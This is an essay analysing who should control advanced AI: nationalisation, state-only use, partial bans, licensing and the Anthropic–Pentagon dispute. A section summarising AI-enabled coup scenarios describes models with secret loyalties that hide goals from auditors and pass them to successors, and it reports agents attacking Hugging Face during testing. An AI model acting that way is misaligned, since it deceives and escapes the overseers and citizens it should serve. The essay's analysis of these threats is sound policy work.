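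The left disagrees about who should own AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own it because companies built it from humanity's collective work. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers that AI is a tool for cheapening labour, whoever owns it. The office worker would lose her job to a state-owned model just as surely as to a private one. Nationalisation would help her only if the government limited how employers used the model or shared enough of the proceeds.

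### A project inside the security services

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on alignment at OpenAI, expects the government to take charge of advanced AI for military reasons. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that officials will wake up suddenly, as they did in the Second World War, and that the leading companies will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge under government direction. He thinks they might stay formally private, like aircraft makers that work for the Pentagon. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* dates the predicted takeover to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

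*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on espionage. It claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, and cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the commission that advises Congress on China. According to Futurism, even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were "a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

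Most people would never use the system such a project built. They would benefit indirectly, from a stronger defence and perhaps from civilian products later. The first nuclear power stations came about a decade after the first atomic bombs, and a similar delay would use up most of the heart patient's 12 years. Government control would also not make the work safe by itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyses a scenario in which the US government runs AGI development directly, sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks.

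### An international laboratory

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its members would impose a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium, though companies could still build narrow tools. The consortium would share the benefits of its work among its signatories.

People often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for an AI laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, richer members pay more, and CERN publishes its results. An AI laboratory could copy the voting, but it could not publish the weights of a dangerous model without giving up control of it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has suggested copying Intelsat instead, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat gave members votes in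 proportion to their investment, and the United States started with about 61%.

The farmer has the most to gain from an international laboratory, because it is the only one of the four that could give her government a formal say. Her government's influence would depend on the voting rule. One vote per country would make it equal to the United States, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States would join. The United States would be more likely to join under Intelsat's rule, but her government would then have almost no influence.

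### A public option

The journalist Ezra Klein has proposed that the government develop a model to compete with private ones. Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, as a precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the government's factories on the Tennessee River and lease its dam, but Congress turned him down, and the authority later supplied the region's electricity.

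Switzerland already has something close to a public option. In 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion text fragments. Apertus was well behind the best commercial systems. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would therefore prohibit training another model like it.

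A public option widens access and might hold down private companies' prices. It cannot stop a race or keep a dangerous model out of private hands, because those companies carry on as before. The arguments for state-only use therefore give a public option little support.

### Why the state might be the safer owner

Aschenbrenner's most general argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can overrule one, but nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, as Adam Thierer notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The decision may have been right, but a private firm was deciding who could have a dangerous capability.

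Secrecy weakens the argument that elections would hold the state accountable for how it uses AI. Voters can't punish a government for something they don't know about, and the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from most of Congress and largely from Truman until he became president. Elections also cover many issues at once, so people who dislike a government's AI policy may still vote for that government because of its position on taxes or abortion.

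A single project would remove the pressure of domestic competition. Suppose the leading American company is three weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. It can delay a release for extra tests by only about three weeks without losing first place. If all the American companies merged into one project, it would only have to stay ahead of China. MIRI's researchers estimate the American lead over China at about six months. The project could spend much of that time on safety, but it couldn't use the same lead again for a later delay.

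Forethought considered this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralising. A merger would end the race inside the United States, but it could speed up the race with China. The merged project might move faster by pooling the companies' chips, and Beijing might try harder in response to an openly national effort. Forethought worried more about concentrated power, because a single project would have no domestic rival to check it and would make it easier for a few officials to seize power with AI.

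The security argument is also mixed. A single project has fewer buildings and people to guard, and a government can vet staff in ways a company can't. But concentrating the work in one project also makes that project a more valuable target. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow from Los Alamos, a highly secret government laboratory, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

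Supporters also point out that governments already keep some dangerous capabilities out of private hands. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this precedent to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose that governments track advanced chips as they track material for nuclear weapons, and that developers guard model weights against theft and build in safeguards that stop terrorists from getting help with weapons. But their plan would still let companies develop AI. They argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rival states would see it as a bid for dominance and would probably try to sabotage it.

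Nuclear law allows only states to have the bomb, and the main treaty limits it to five of them, while the conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid even governments to have them. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous for companies could therefore support either state-only use or a ban that includes governments. The case for state-only use also needs a reason to think officials would control the technology better than companies would, or misuse it less.

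### The free-market replies

Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He counts the talks that Trump officials reportedly held with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares as soft nationalisation. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms can try and most fail. If the government were in charge, officials would choose the firms, the technical methods and the permitted applications, and there would be no competitors to expose a bad choice.

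He prefers broad taxes and general regulations to ownership. A tax could fund Sanders's annual payments without giving officials any influence over a model's output. It would not address Aschenbrenner's concern, because a company that pays its taxes still holds the weights.

In *The government has no business in AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute doubts that officials could build advanced AI. It points to the tax agency's outdated software and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website. A government developer would have to compete with the richest companies in history for the same engineers and chips, and legislators would fight over where to put its data centres. The institute predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished.

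These are fair objections to a public option, which has to win customers. They are weaker against a takeover, because the government would inherit working models and their staff, though the staff might resign. The Manhattan Project and the space programme show that governments can build difficult things when they make them a priority. For anyone who accepts MIRI's account of the danger, a state monopoly would be better than competition even if it slowed development, because slower development would itself be an advantage.

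David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, is more worried about a government that does the job well. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He meant a future government hostile to conservatives. When he gave the warning, the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance.

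### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon did

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later it insisted on "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then gave up every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision.

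The department held that a private vendor should not dictate how it uses technology it has bought, provided the use is lawful. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Trump then ordered every federal agency, on 27 February 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically kept that label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The department had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

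Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for the company. She found that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

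The majority was concerned that Anthropic could change the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought this concern was sufficiently supported because Anthropic had trained the military version and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with that version after delivery. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from buying it.

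The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The department has already found other suppliers, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to their models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

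### What would limit a model the state owned

If the government had owned Claude, it would have had no supplier to argue with. Officials would have decided what the model refused to do, and they, rather than the supplier, would have held the power to alter it that worried the appeals court. The department wanted that control and has a democratic argument for it, since nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy. Whether the two uses went ahead would then have depended on the law and on whether people inside the government were willing to object.

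The law leaves large gaps. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, so an AI could combine these records to conduct extensive surveillance within "all lawful uses". People who suspect that the government is watching them have trouble suing, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court rejected a suit by plaintiffs who could not show that they were being watched. The department's 2012 weapons policy called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite such a policy without asking Congress.

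Officials who object have less legal protection than a company does. Anthropic won in California because the First Amendment protected its public criticism. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistleblower laws protect some of these employees, but much less when their work is classified.

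AI may also leave fewer people in a position to object. An OpenAI researcher, writing for himself in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, points out that authoritarian governments have always needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, one person in a hundred informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. The same proportion of Americans would be about 3.4 million people, any of whom might refuse or leak. AI agents would do neither, and an agent told to audit a taxpayer might have no way to know she was picked for political reasons.

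A private supplier is a weak safeguard too, since the department could replace Anthropic within months. But replacing Anthropic did not remove the restrictions. The same researcher reports that OpenAI's contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data, and forbids using its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI can also install its own safeguards and post its own engineers with the military. He thinks these safeguards and engineers will matter more than the contract's wording, and that classified work makes abuse harder to detect. The department could have refused the terms, but the public was paying attention after February, and the department needed a supplier, which a government that owned its model would not.

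Neither company's terms protected everyone. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance covered only Americans, and the researcher acknowledges that OpenAI's contract does not rule out mass surveillance of people abroad. The American government was about as free to watch the farmer after the dispute as before it, and state ownership would not have changed that.

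## Why a partial ban might be worse than a full ban or none

A ban on advanced AI that exempted the government could turn out worse for most people than either a full ban or no ban, even though it looks like a compromise between them. Officials could keep building stronger systems while everyone else had only what the law still allowed.

A partial ban might be worse than a full ban or none if three claims are true. The first is that ordinary people benefit from using advanced AI themselves. The second is that most of the danger comes from the strongest systems, however few people use them. The third is that people are worse off when somebody with power over them has much stronger AI than they have. In that case, a ban that binds the public but not the powerful would remove the public's benefit, keep most of the danger and widen the gap in access. A full ban would also remove the benefit,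 but it would remove the danger and the gap too. With no ban, the danger would remain, but people would keep the benefit and the gap would be narrower than under a partial ban.

Any of these claims could be false. If the main danger were a terrorist with an open-weight model, for example, keeping such models from the public would remove most of that danger, and a partial ban might be the best policy.

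Economists know the general problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When one requirement of the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make matters worse. Bostrom uses the same name when he discusses how a pause on AI could backfire. The harm a partial ban does depends on whom or what it leaves out.

### When the state is exempt

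Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains in detail how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Current systems have come closest to that level in hacking, and no army yet has robots that could replace its infantry.

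Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials willing to help. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. A leader with obedient machines would not have to persuade anyone. He also would not need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

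AI systems could become loyal to a single leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to buy military robots. The head of state insists that they obey him, as commander-in-chief, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts his directives first. This would be especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check his power, such as an electoral commission.

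A model could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for one person. If it helped build the next model, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a chosen moment. Forethought considers that kind of deception basic and easy to discover, but an auditor with weaker AI than the developer's might miss a more sophisticated version.

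An exemption for the state would make all this harder to prevent. Forethought argues that a small group would find it difficult to take over if everyone had access to the same abilities, because others could keep it in check. If only the state could use advanced AI, nobody outside the government would have a comparable model to examine the official one with. The army might also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all its systems at once.

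This is a stronger reason to prefer a full ban over state-only use than to prefer open development over it, because a company head could also stage a coup. Forethought describes one who replaces his staff with AI, builds a huge industrial base and, when the government tries to break up the company, switches its factories to making drones. Open development is safer only if several developers remain about equally advanced. The scenarios are invented, so they show how a coup might work but not how likely one is.

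Forethought recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, but giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems and keeping weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. It also recommends that armies buy AI from more than one developer and that no single person be able to direct enough machines to stage a coup. These conditions would make a state exemption from a ban much less dangerous, though a determined leader might remove some of them.

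Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A mild form of privileged state access already exists in the United States, where developers may show the government a covered model before they release it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that Trump signed the order creating this arrangement two days before Anthropic reopened the idea of a pause, and describes the growing ties between AI developers and the security agencies as potentially troubling. The current arrangement gives the government only a month's early access to a model that the public will soon get, whereas under a ban with an exemption the public would never get it.

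### When companies keep the strongest models

Licensing could create a similar gap in favour of private organisations. In July 2023, researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed that the most capable models meet safety standards, which a regulator might enforce through licences. Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that this could leave a few organisations more powerful than any state.

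Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will do no harm with it. A developer who has to give that guarantee must therefore keep the model on its own servers and offer the public a narrow service, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests. The developer's staff still have access to the whole model and can retrain it for a new task, study its parameters and use it to build a successor.

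That last use makes the gap grow. Suppose the strongest system doubles in ability, by some measure, every four months, and the public gets each model six months late. The public is then behind by a factor of about 2.8. If AI begins to do most AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month delay leaves the public behind by a factor of 64.

Howard expected everyone who wanted money or power to seek full access. Some would steal the weights or bribe an employee, and others would spend about $100 million to train their own model. He described a world of "haves" and "have-nots" in which criminals could get access more easily than an office worker could. Training has become more expensive since then. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027, so fewer organisations can afford to train their own model than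 he assumed.

He would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Anyone who connected a model to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and sometimes pass a safety check first. Open-weight models would let experts everywhere look for threats and build defences. This works if defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do. That may be true of software, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it, but a new disease could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

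Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, but events have since weakened this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Testing is a kind of use, so Howard was literally right, but a law that covered only finished products would not have covered the test. The attack does support his view of who holds the dangerous access, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and a rule that only kept models from the public would not have stopped them.

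Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast is a weak basis for waiting after three years of rapid progress.

### When one country stops alone

If the United States banned advanced AI and China did not, Americans would lose the benefit of new domestic models while still facing whatever danger the Chinese ones carried. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, describes this as a common objection to a pause. The developers most likely to obey a pause are the ones who care most about safety, so it holds back the wrong people.

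Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in that debate, expected the least cautious researchers to move to laboratories in other countries, perhaps by working remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to train their models remotely on foreign chips. Governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead while they could. As they caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly, even though a gradual restart would be safest.

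One proposed answer is to keep the pause shorter than the country's lead over its rivals. *Pause For Thought* gives the example of a country two years ahead, which could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. MIRI's researchers estimate that the American lead is six months, which would allow only a short pause. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could easily last longer than that.

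The loss might be smaller than this suggests. Chinese developers learn from American research and can train their models on the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down if American development stopped. The farmer could also run a Chinese open-weight model, as could the office worker unless the law forbade her to use it. For both of them, the access gap would be narrower than under state-only use, but a government neither of them elected would make the decisions about safety.

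### When a pause stores up progress

A pause on large training runs may not stop improvements in chips and algorithms. Those improvements would build up into an overhang, meaning unused progress that developers could apply all at once when the pause ends. AI would then improve in one jump instead of gradually, and people would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between.

A rough calculation shows how large the jump could be. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. After a three-year pause, the same budget would buy 3³ × 1.3³, or about 59 times, as much effective training as before. If the pause also slowed research, so that algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would buy about 7 times as much.

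Overhang is therefore a reason to restrict research and chips as well as training, as MIRI's draft treaty does. *Pause For Thought* assumes that a six-month pause would not slow hardware progress. That seems reasonable for six months but not for ten years, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of the best chips, and manufacturers would invest less if those orders stopped.

The extra time from a pause may also be less useful than supporters hope. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research does badly when researchers have no advanced models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she points out, they had nothing like a general intelligence to test and spent their time mostly on theory. The comparison is imperfect, since a pause today would leave them with far better models than they had in 2019, but it would still keep them from studying the more capable systems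 that worry MIRI most.

Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. It might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that reduces no real risk. A short pause might also become permanent without anyone choosing it, which he compares to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but puts it off every time she reaches the edge. A pause could also keep being extended if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. The heart patient, who has the least time to wait, would have little say in each extension.

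Only some of these problems leave people worse off than no pause would. If cheats keep developing AI in secret, supporters can fairly reply that the pause has merely failed and the world is back in the race it would have had anyway. A military exemption or a large overhang does more damage because it creates a new danger.

Bostrom's comparison gives some support to the claim that a full ban could be better than a partial one. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government carries more risk of militarisation and of officials seizing power. An international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective inspection, might avoid both risks, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent and might lead towards a global police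 state.

### A worked example

A small model makes the argument easier to test. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything. Let *a* be the strength of the best AI that a person can use, and *A* the strength of the best AI that anyone can use. Each unit of her own access is worth *b* to her, and each unit of the gap between her and the best-equipped user costs her *c*. Finally, *r* is the chance of a catastrophe and *L* is what she would lose in one. Her result is

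b·a − c·(A − a) − r·L

In this example, b and c are 1 and L is 100. A full ban leaves everyone with the same weak AI and, if it works perfectly, removes the risk of catastrophe. If development proceeds, an ordinary person gets fairly strong AI, companies keep something stronger, and the risk is 10%. A partial ban that allows only states to use advanced AI halves the risk to 5% but leaves her with the weak AI.

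| Policy | Her access (a) | Strongest access (A) | Risk (r) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Development proceeds | 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 6 − 4 − 10 | −8 |
| State-only use | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 − 9 − 5 | −13 |

State-only use comes last even though it is safer than letting development proceed. She gains five points from the halved risk but loses five from lost access and another five from the wider gap.

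This order follows from the numbers, and different numbers could reverse it. Each unit of access the public loses subtracts b + c, or two points, which is as much as adding 0.02 to the risk. State-only use takes away five units, so it beats letting development proceed only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.10. If the risk starts at 0.10, even a perfectly safe state project would only tie. If the risk started at 0.30 and the state brought it below 0.20, state-only use would come out ahead.

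If the state also gave the public access of 5 and the risk stayed at 0.05, the result would be 5 − 5 − 5, or −5, which is better than −8. The break-even level of access is 3.5. Anyone who wants the state in charge therefore has a strong reason to insist that it also run a public service.

The harm from the gap, c, matters just as much. If c were zero, state-only use and open development would both score −4. People accept many gaps in access and benefit from some of them, as the heart patient does when her surgeon has better instruments than she does. A gap harms her when the people with more access have interests that conflict with hers and nobody can restrain them, so c depends partly on how much she trusts them. If she trusts her government enough to set c at 0.4 for the state but leaves it at 1 for the companies, state-only use scores −7.6 and narrowly beats open development.

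The table unfairly favors the full ban because it allows for things going wrong only in the other two rows. Suppose a ban turns into state-only use with probability *p*, either because lawmakers add an exemption or because some government builds a system in secret. The ban's expected result is then (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−13), or 1 − 14p. That is better than −8 as long as p is below 9 ÷ 14, about 0.64. Against a state that shares access of 5, the ban is better only if p is below about 0.43. The value of p depends on how well a ban could be enforced and on the politics around it.

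Letting development proceed is the best option when the risk is small. With the other numbers unchanged, it beats a perfect ban if the risk is below 1%, and a ban with a 50% chance of decaying if the risk is below 8%.

The three people from the earlier examples would not all put the same numbers into the model. The office worker has about 57 years left and the heart patient about 12, so if L is 100 for the office worker, it might be 21 for the patient. With b still at 1, the patient scores 1 under a full ban, about −0.1 if development proceeds and about −9 under state-only use. She would prefer open development to the ban if each unit of access were worth at least a quarter more to her, which is plausible for someone waiting for a treatment. State-only use is very bad for her unless the state passes on the medical benefits.

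The farmer may get much less from open development than an American does. If she scored only 3 for access, her total would be 3 − 7 − 10, or −14, slightly worse than under state-only use. The argument against partial bans depends on people getting access when there is no ban. If most people can't afford strong models, or companies withhold those models, open development would already produce much of the gap that a partial ban would create.

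The model leaves out a lot. In it, harm grows steadily with the gap, but a coup would probably become possible only after the gap passed some critical point. It also assumes that risk doesn't depend on public access, though giving the public stronger AI models could raise the risk. This second omission favours open development and matters most for weapons.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

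Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the claim that a two-tier restriction is worse than none. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which governments began signing in 1968, lets five countries have nuclear weapons and prohibits all its other members from having them. The treaty is unequal and leaves the most destructive weapons with the most powerful states, but most people are probably safer than they would have been if every government had built them.

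In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. To illustrate how much the smaller number might reduce the risk of nuclear war, suppose that each nuclear power has an independent 1% chance of starting one in any decade. The chance of at least one war in a decade is then about 9% with nine nuclear powers and about 22% with 25.

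The treaty isn't the only reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further. Bombs are expensive and hard to make, and countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about what to conclude from this history. According to *Pause For Thought*, Gerald Monroe thought an AI pause looked impossible because many countries had built nuclear weapons. David Manheim replied that some arms treaties had worked and that more countries would have nuclear weapons without international cooperation. He later conceded that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought. This makes partial measures look more practical, but it doesn't make them more desirable.

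In the model, b is zero for a nuclear weapon because the farmer gains nothing from having one, so a rule against it does not directly hurt her. She could gain a lot from a good general AI model. The treaty also protects the useful part of nuclear technology. Members without weapons may run reactors under inspection, and inspectors can tell a reactor from a warhead. With AI, as Howard argues, the same model can do both helpful and harmful work, which makes it much harder to share the helpful uses without the harmful ones.

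Advanced AI could help a ruler read his citizens' mail, replace the civil service or arrest one opponent in a crowd. A nuclear arsenal does little to help him control his own country, so citizens are likely to be harmed more when only the state has advanced AI than when only the state has nuclear weapons.

But AI may be like nuclear weapons in that the danger grows with the number of people who have it. If a strong model could design a cheap weapon with no defence against it, every additional user would add to the risk, and even a state monopoly that nobody trusted might be better than general access. Under MIRI's theory, however, even a single careful government can cause the catastrophe by accident, so a monopoly would help only by slowing the race or improving security.

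The nuclear example therefore supports reserving some abilities, especially those useful mainly for killing people, for a few closely supervised institutions. It gives much less support to reserving general-purpose AI, which people want for its ordinary uses.

### Whether partial bans lead to full ones

Supporters of partial measures can reply that even a flawed ban might establish that governments can restrict AI, create a body of trained inspectors and make a stronger law easier to pass. This was part of the appeal of a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including many who took part in a debate later that year. But *Pause For Thought* reports that the debate's organisers could find nobody to argue for a six-month pause, because the signatories had used the letter to show support for other, mostly more ambitious plans.

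Some moratoriums have been temporary, while others have become indefinite bans. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points out that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The 2014 American moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous was also temporary. Barnett worries that a pause on AI could become indefinite, which he thinks would probably do more harm than good.

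Those examples show how long restrictions lasted, but the stepping-stone argument depends more on whether restrictions spread to people they had originally left free. The record on that is mixed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to cut their production of the main ozone-depleting gases by only half. Within five years, governments had agreed to phase the gases out completely. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but allowed countries to keep them. Governments agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993.

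In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But more than half a century after the treaty was signed, none of the five has given up its arsenal, and the treaty still has different rules for them than for its other members.

A few cases can't establish a rule, but the difference between them makes sense. The ozone and Geneva agreements restricted powerful countries from the beginning, so tightening them extended limits those countries had already accepted. The nuclear treaty gave five governments a privilege, and they have had a strong reason to keep it. An AI law that exempted the armed forces would probably follow the nuclear pattern. Commanders would come to rely on the stronger systems, contractors would earn money from them, and both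 would lobby against ending the exemption.

A limit that applied to everyone but started high would be more likely to tighten over time. Governments could begin by prohibiting only the largest training runs, in military data centres as well as private ones, and lower the limit as the evidence changed. Even this might be too slow, because the move from banning the use of biological weapons to banning their possession took 47 years. Bostrom's warning about acting too early also applies, though somewhat less after the incidents of 2026 than in 2023, when most of the danger was still hypothetical.

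*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", or giving governments the ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows they need to. It finds the case for an idealised form of restraint quite strong, but treats whether real forms are feasible and desirable as the hard questions. A register of chips and a trained inspectorate would be useful brakes, and a later full ban would need both. But a government that meant to keep advanced AI for itself could use them just as well to stop everyone else from developing it. The law that creates them would therefore have to say whether inspectors can enter military data centres.

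## The case for licensing, pacing and tiered access

Governments could use trained inspectors and a register of chips without banning anything. Many people in the AI industry think the best options lie outside the choice between a full ban, open development and state-only use. They would let companies build advanced AI but require outside approval, slow the work down, or give new abilities to defenders first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster.

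In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, open development scored −8 for an ordinary person, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose licensing reduces her access by one unit because some models reach her late or in a weaker form. That lowers her score by two points, one for the lost access and one for the wider gap. Each percentage point of risk also counts for one point, so she is better off only if licensing cuts the risk by more than two percentage points. If it halves the risk, her score rises to −5. A ban that worked perfectly would do better than this, at 1, but a ban with more than a 43% chance of turning into state-only use would do worse.

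### Licensing with outside audits

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a licensing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, qualified outside testers would examine the most capable models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or withdraw one already on sale.

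His November proposals, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, would apply earlier in the process. A developer would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Rules at that stage would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

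Under this system, the public would keep most AI products, and developers would have to show that their products were safe enough to sell. Published criteria could replace the informal approvals of 2026. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A patient harmed by a licensed model could then still sue its maker for failing to take reasonable care.

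Aviation shows the value and limits of licensing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An AI regulator would also rely heavily on developers' knowledge, and it could not withdraw an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention argues that keeping dangerous abilities from the public would require limiting open weights and even online access to capable models.

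Aircraft inspectors also know roughly what makes a wing fail. But according to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous an AI model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Embedded evaluators partly address this problem, because they can watch how a company trains a model as well as test the result. According to thezvi, however, companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

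Opponents on the other side say licensing would protect the companies that ask for it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the charge on the day he published his June essay. Compliance costs could well favour large firms. A $10 million audit would barely matter to a trillion-dollar company but would take a fifth of a start-up's $50 million budget. Congress could reduce the problem by licensing only the most capable models and paying for small firms' tests.

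Amodei's own comparison also suggests that licensing may not be enough for long. In June he wrote that the strongest systems might soon be less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Governments do not let companies sell those to the public, however carefully the companies test them. If he is right about where the technology is going, licensing might only delay the choice between a ban and state-only use.

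### Slowing down together

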